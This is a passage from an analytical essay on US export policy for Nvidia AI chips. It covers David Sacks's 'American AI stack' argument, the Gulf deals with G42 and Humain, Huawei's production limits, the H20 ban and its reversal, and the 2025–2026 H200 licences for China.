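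Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and soon returned, testified to the Senate on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Two days earlier, he had answered questions from House members in private for more than eleven hours. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) summarizes his defense as a claim that Nvidia did not know. Palihapitiya had predicted in April 2025 that the company would plead "plausible deniability".

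A Republican senator has demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the company received. The Senate committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Huang's admission refutes the claim that the equipment is too bulky to smuggle, but it does not show that chips are being diverted from the Gulf deals. None of these cases involves G42 or Humain, and the largest ones concern buyers in Southeast Asia, which supports the narrower version of what Sacks said. However, in January 2025 Reuters cited a source who said organized smugglers were sending AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. Sacks could reasonably argue that the new terms would prevent this, but he ignored that four-month-old report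 when he called the concern fake.

### Licences and deliveries

The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Microsoft received approval in September 2025 to send the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s to the UAE, but the Gulf companies waited until November 19 for approval. That day, Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum in Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with the company. Hours after the forum, Commerce authorized the export of up to 35,000 GB300s to both G42 and Humain, Hancock reports.

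On July 10, 2026, the administration went further for the UAE and lifted the licence requirement on advanced chips for the Emirati government and approved companies (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42 qualified, as did Amazon, Apple and Musk's xAI for their operations there. According to Freifeld, Commerce cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, decades of cooperation against Iran's allies, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These reasons had little to do with Sacks's argument about China. Saudi Arabia did not get the same exemption, so Humain still needs licences.

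The war also put the sites at risk, since a five-gigawatt campus is a conspicuous target. Nvidia said in October that its Middle East plans had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Late that month, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as due to open in 2026. Humain announced a program with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

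These figures allow a rough estimate of what 200 megawatts means in chips:

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 ≈ 64,500 chips

At the reported rate of 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would have received a million by the end of 2026. The first stage of the UAE's flagship project would account for only about 6% of that number, though Microsoft and others have some chips elsewhere in the country. Outsiders will also find it harder to track deliveries, because approved buyers in the UAE no longer have to apply for licences.

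Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts, probably with closer checks on who ends up using the chips.

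## The American AI stack and chip sales to China

Sacks defended the Gulf deals with an argument that could apply to almost any country, and by the end of 2025 he was applying it to China. He explained it that December to the radio host Hugh Hewitt, in an interview published as *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025). Together with what he had told podcast listeners earlier in the year, it has four steps:

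1. The largest ecosystem wins a technology contest. Developers write apps for the platform with the most users, and users then stay for the apps.
2. Buyers of American chips come to depend on American software and cloud services. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, the company's software for running calculations on them, and would have to adapt their code to leave.
3. A country that can't get American chips will buy Huawei's and run Chinese models on them, such as DeepSeek's.
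4. The United States should therefore sell widely, and early, before Huawei can make enough chips to compete.

The first step describes app stores well, but AI models are easier to replace. A company that rents a model over the internet can often switch to a rival's with modest changes to its software. Sacks also discussed AI competition in November 2025 on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). StationLM's *Replay 2025*, an automated summary of the conversation, lists OpenAI as one of five model companies that keep overtaking each other. If that is right, none has locked in its customers yet, though the case for lock-in is stronger for chips.

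### From the podcast stage to an executive order

On July 23, 2025, *All-In* and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, held an event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race" to mark the AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations. In *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, Goldman (2025) reports that Sacks produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from venture capital. Sacks then presented it on stage with his co-hosts. One recommendation was to make it easier to export American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies sell the chips in question.

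The hosts looked back on the event a week later, in All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*. Friedberg, who had organized the program in ten days, said the aim was to counter the idea that AI only destroys jobs. Sacks compared Trump's speech to John F. Kennedy's declaration of a space race. He listed innovation, infrastructure and exports among the speech's main points, and said the United States had to make its technology stack "the global standard". His favorite moment was the ban on "woke AI" in the federal government.

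Trump signed an order the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program in which groups of companies would propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package had to include chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The companies also had to name their target countries and explain who would own and run the data centers. Successful groups could get help from American diplomats and government lenders, but they still needed any export licenses the law required.

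In October 2025 Commerce was still asking the industry how the program should work. The year's largest sales, to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, came two months before the order, so they did not result from it. BIS tried to write parts of the Action Plan into the export rules but withdrew its draft in March 2026. Commerce lifted the licence requirement for approved buyers in the UAE that July, but its reasons had little to do with promoting the stack.

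### How many chips Huawei could make

Sacks's third step depends on Huawei having chips to sell. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Huawei's 2025 production at only about 200,000 AI chips. China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before, so Huawei had plenty of customers at home. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected most or all of Huawei's output to stay in China.

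The chips were also weaker. David Feith (2026), who worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council, told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Applying that range to Huawei's 2025 production gives a rough equivalent in Nvidia chips:

200,000 ÷ 8 = 25,000

200,000 ÷ 5 = 40,000

The reported agreement with the UAE was for 500,000 chips a year. Even if Huawei had sent its entire output to Abu Dhabi, it would have supplied only 5% to 8% of those chips' computing power. Huawei could have supplied a small project, but it could not have replaced Nvidia in the Gulf in 2025.

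The position in 2026 is less clear. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that China's lithography machines can print millions of high-end dies this year for Huawei's AI chips. These machines use light to draw circuits on silicon, and a die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Huawei will get fewer finished chips than dies because some dies are faulty, its Ascend 910C uses two, and each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, whose sale to China the United States has restricted since December 2024.

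Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an article critical of the Biden-era controls. But Feith thinks Nvidia's performance lead could grow to 17 times by 2027. McGuire also doubts that Huawei can catch up. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he disputes Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in making chips.

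Sacks could fairly reply that this is why he wanted to sell early, since a customer that has built its data centers around Nvidia will be harder for Huawei to win later. But Huawei's shortage also gave Washington time to bargain with buyers over security. Fedasiuk and Torres would slow Huawei down another way, by stopping China from buying more lithography machines and restricting servicing of the ones it has.

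### Whether buyers become dependent

Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips. Of 103 Chinese AI models from a single year, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. This supports Sacks's second step for chips, but it fits poorly with the idea of a stack, because Nvidia chips had produced Chinese models that compete with American ones. A customer in a third country can also download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data center.

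CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) challenges the claim about chips too. Google and Anthropic have both moved AI work from Nvidia's chips to others, which suggests that a determined customer can leave CUDA. In a ChinaTalk discussion that Schneider hosted, one critic thought Chinese companies could switch to Huawei in days or weeks once its chips were good enough.

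The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia. The trouble may have come from Huawei's hardware as much as from DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, but either way the company could not simply switch.

Dependence on the American stack probably varies with the buyer. Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance all employ engineers who can rewrite software for a new chip. A government ministry or a small cloud company would find this much harder. Sacks's argument therefore works better for most countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier than for China, where the buyers are among the most able to switch to other chips and the government wants them to.

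### Chips for American companies

Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories and a few memory suppliers, so in a shortage, supplying one customer can delay chips for another. AI Frontiers warns that more exports could make it harder for American companies to get enough chips to train the most advanced models. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it as part of a defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

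The objection is weaker for the Gulf, where American companies were to run at least 80% of the chips, than for sales to Chinese companies. Older chips such as the H200 do not displace newer chips one for one, but TSMC makes both on closely related production lines.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Sacks at first supported limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Sacks defended the restriction on the podcast that month. In May, while arguing for sales to the Gulf, he still said that controls on China "make sense" for the most powerful chips.

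The H20 was a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values:

296 × 8 ≈ 2,370 TPP

The H20's processing power was about half the higher licensing threshold of 4,800. Its performance density of about 2.9 was also just below 3.2, the level at which lighter controls began for chips of its power. But its memory is faster than the H100's. A chip running a trained model repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory as it generates an answer, so fast memory can matter more than fast calculation. Feith makes the same point about the H20's value for large-scale use.

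The administration changed course in July and agreed to license the H20. In August Nvidia accepted the condition that the government would take 15% of the revenue, which Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) describe as an export fee in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Lutnick connected the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". An article in The Free Press (2025) quoted the remark and called this logic "fatally flawed". Sacks later gave Hewitt a similar explanation in milder words, saying that selling China older chips takes revenue from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

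Both reasons already applied in April, when Sacks supported the ban. Huawei already wanted the Chinese market, and Chinese developers already used CUDA. The trade talks better explain the timing.

Some outside analysts agreed with the new policy. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own faster. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepts that Biden's controls had greatly strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that the Trump administration could undo this by selling H20s. Beijing now had its own reasons to want independence. Chinese buyers had also just seen Washington ban a chip and allow it again within about three months, which gave them little reason to rely on American supply.

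China responded in September by telling its companies not to buy Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. ITIF, a think tank that favors the sales, concludes that the American ban had done what China wanted by protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* raises another possibility, that Xi Jinping refused the H20 in the hope of being offered something better.

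### The H200

Something better came on December 8, 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, a decision covered in CSET's *Trump gives Nvidia green light to sell advanced AI chips to China* (2025). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. By BIS's measure it is far stronger than the chip that China had turned down:

15,830 ÷ 2,370 ≈ 6.7

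A speaker at a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, noted that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years. Trump continued to exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from sales to China.

Sacks defended the decision to Hewitt eight days later. He said American policy since the Biden administration had been to let China buy "lagging" chips but not leading ones, and that the H200 had become a lagging chip. This is a fair description of the H20, which Nvidia sold legally under Biden, but not of the H200. Biden's officials had set fixed limits on performance, so a chip did not become legal because Nvidia had released a better one. The H200's performance was more than three times the higher threshold.

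Sacks also said that H200 sales would take market share from Huawei and deprive it of money to expand. Otherwise, he argued, Huawei would use its protected home market to grow and then export cheap chips worldwide. Huawei's limited production weakens this argument. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The argument becomes more plausible as Huawei's output grows and the company has to look for customers.

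Sacks then conceded that he expected Beijing to refuse the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence and to support Huawei. Hewitt took this as a complete answer to critics of the sale. A refusal would address the fear that China would gain a lot of computing power, but it would also leave the policy with little benefit, because China can't become dependent on chips its government won't let in.

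Critics had been saying much the same about Beijing's intentions. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, published by the conservative think tank American Compass, compares the addiction theory to the hopes for trade with China in 1999. It argues that China admits foreign companies only until it has learned enough to push them out. AEI made the same objection in a November 2026 article, *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*. Feith contrasts the sales with the administration's own Action Plan, which recommended denying advanced computing power to adversaries, and says that chip policy has since become less clear.

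Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised a different problem in an interview reposted by TechYes. He said China had been short of chips for data centers abroad, but companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could now fill those data centers with American chips and offer Chinese models to the rest of the world. Other countries would then be using American chips without American models and applications, the half of the stack that Sacks most wanted to spread.

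### What reached China

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing H200 applications individually. On their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China, the chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. Because the tariff applied to imports, it avoided the constitutional objection to the H20 fee. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

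Approval led to few deliveries at first. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that they were still negligible in mid-July. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

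That condition made Sullivan's scenario more likely, because the obvious place to use a chip that can't enter China is a data center abroad. The BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts that use, because its threshold for remote access is about 760 H200s' worth of computing power, less than 1% of one company's allowance.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was close to the $3 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026, so Nvidia was again a serious competitor for a few months. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more, but she did not give a reason.

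Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by then. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At about $25,000 each, the price CSIS used for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000 chips, so most of the stored chips must come from other sales, unless the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The stored chips have as much computing power as twelve countries could have imported under the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. Morrison Foerster notes that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip legally shipped there has already passed the American controls and needs only Beijing's approval.
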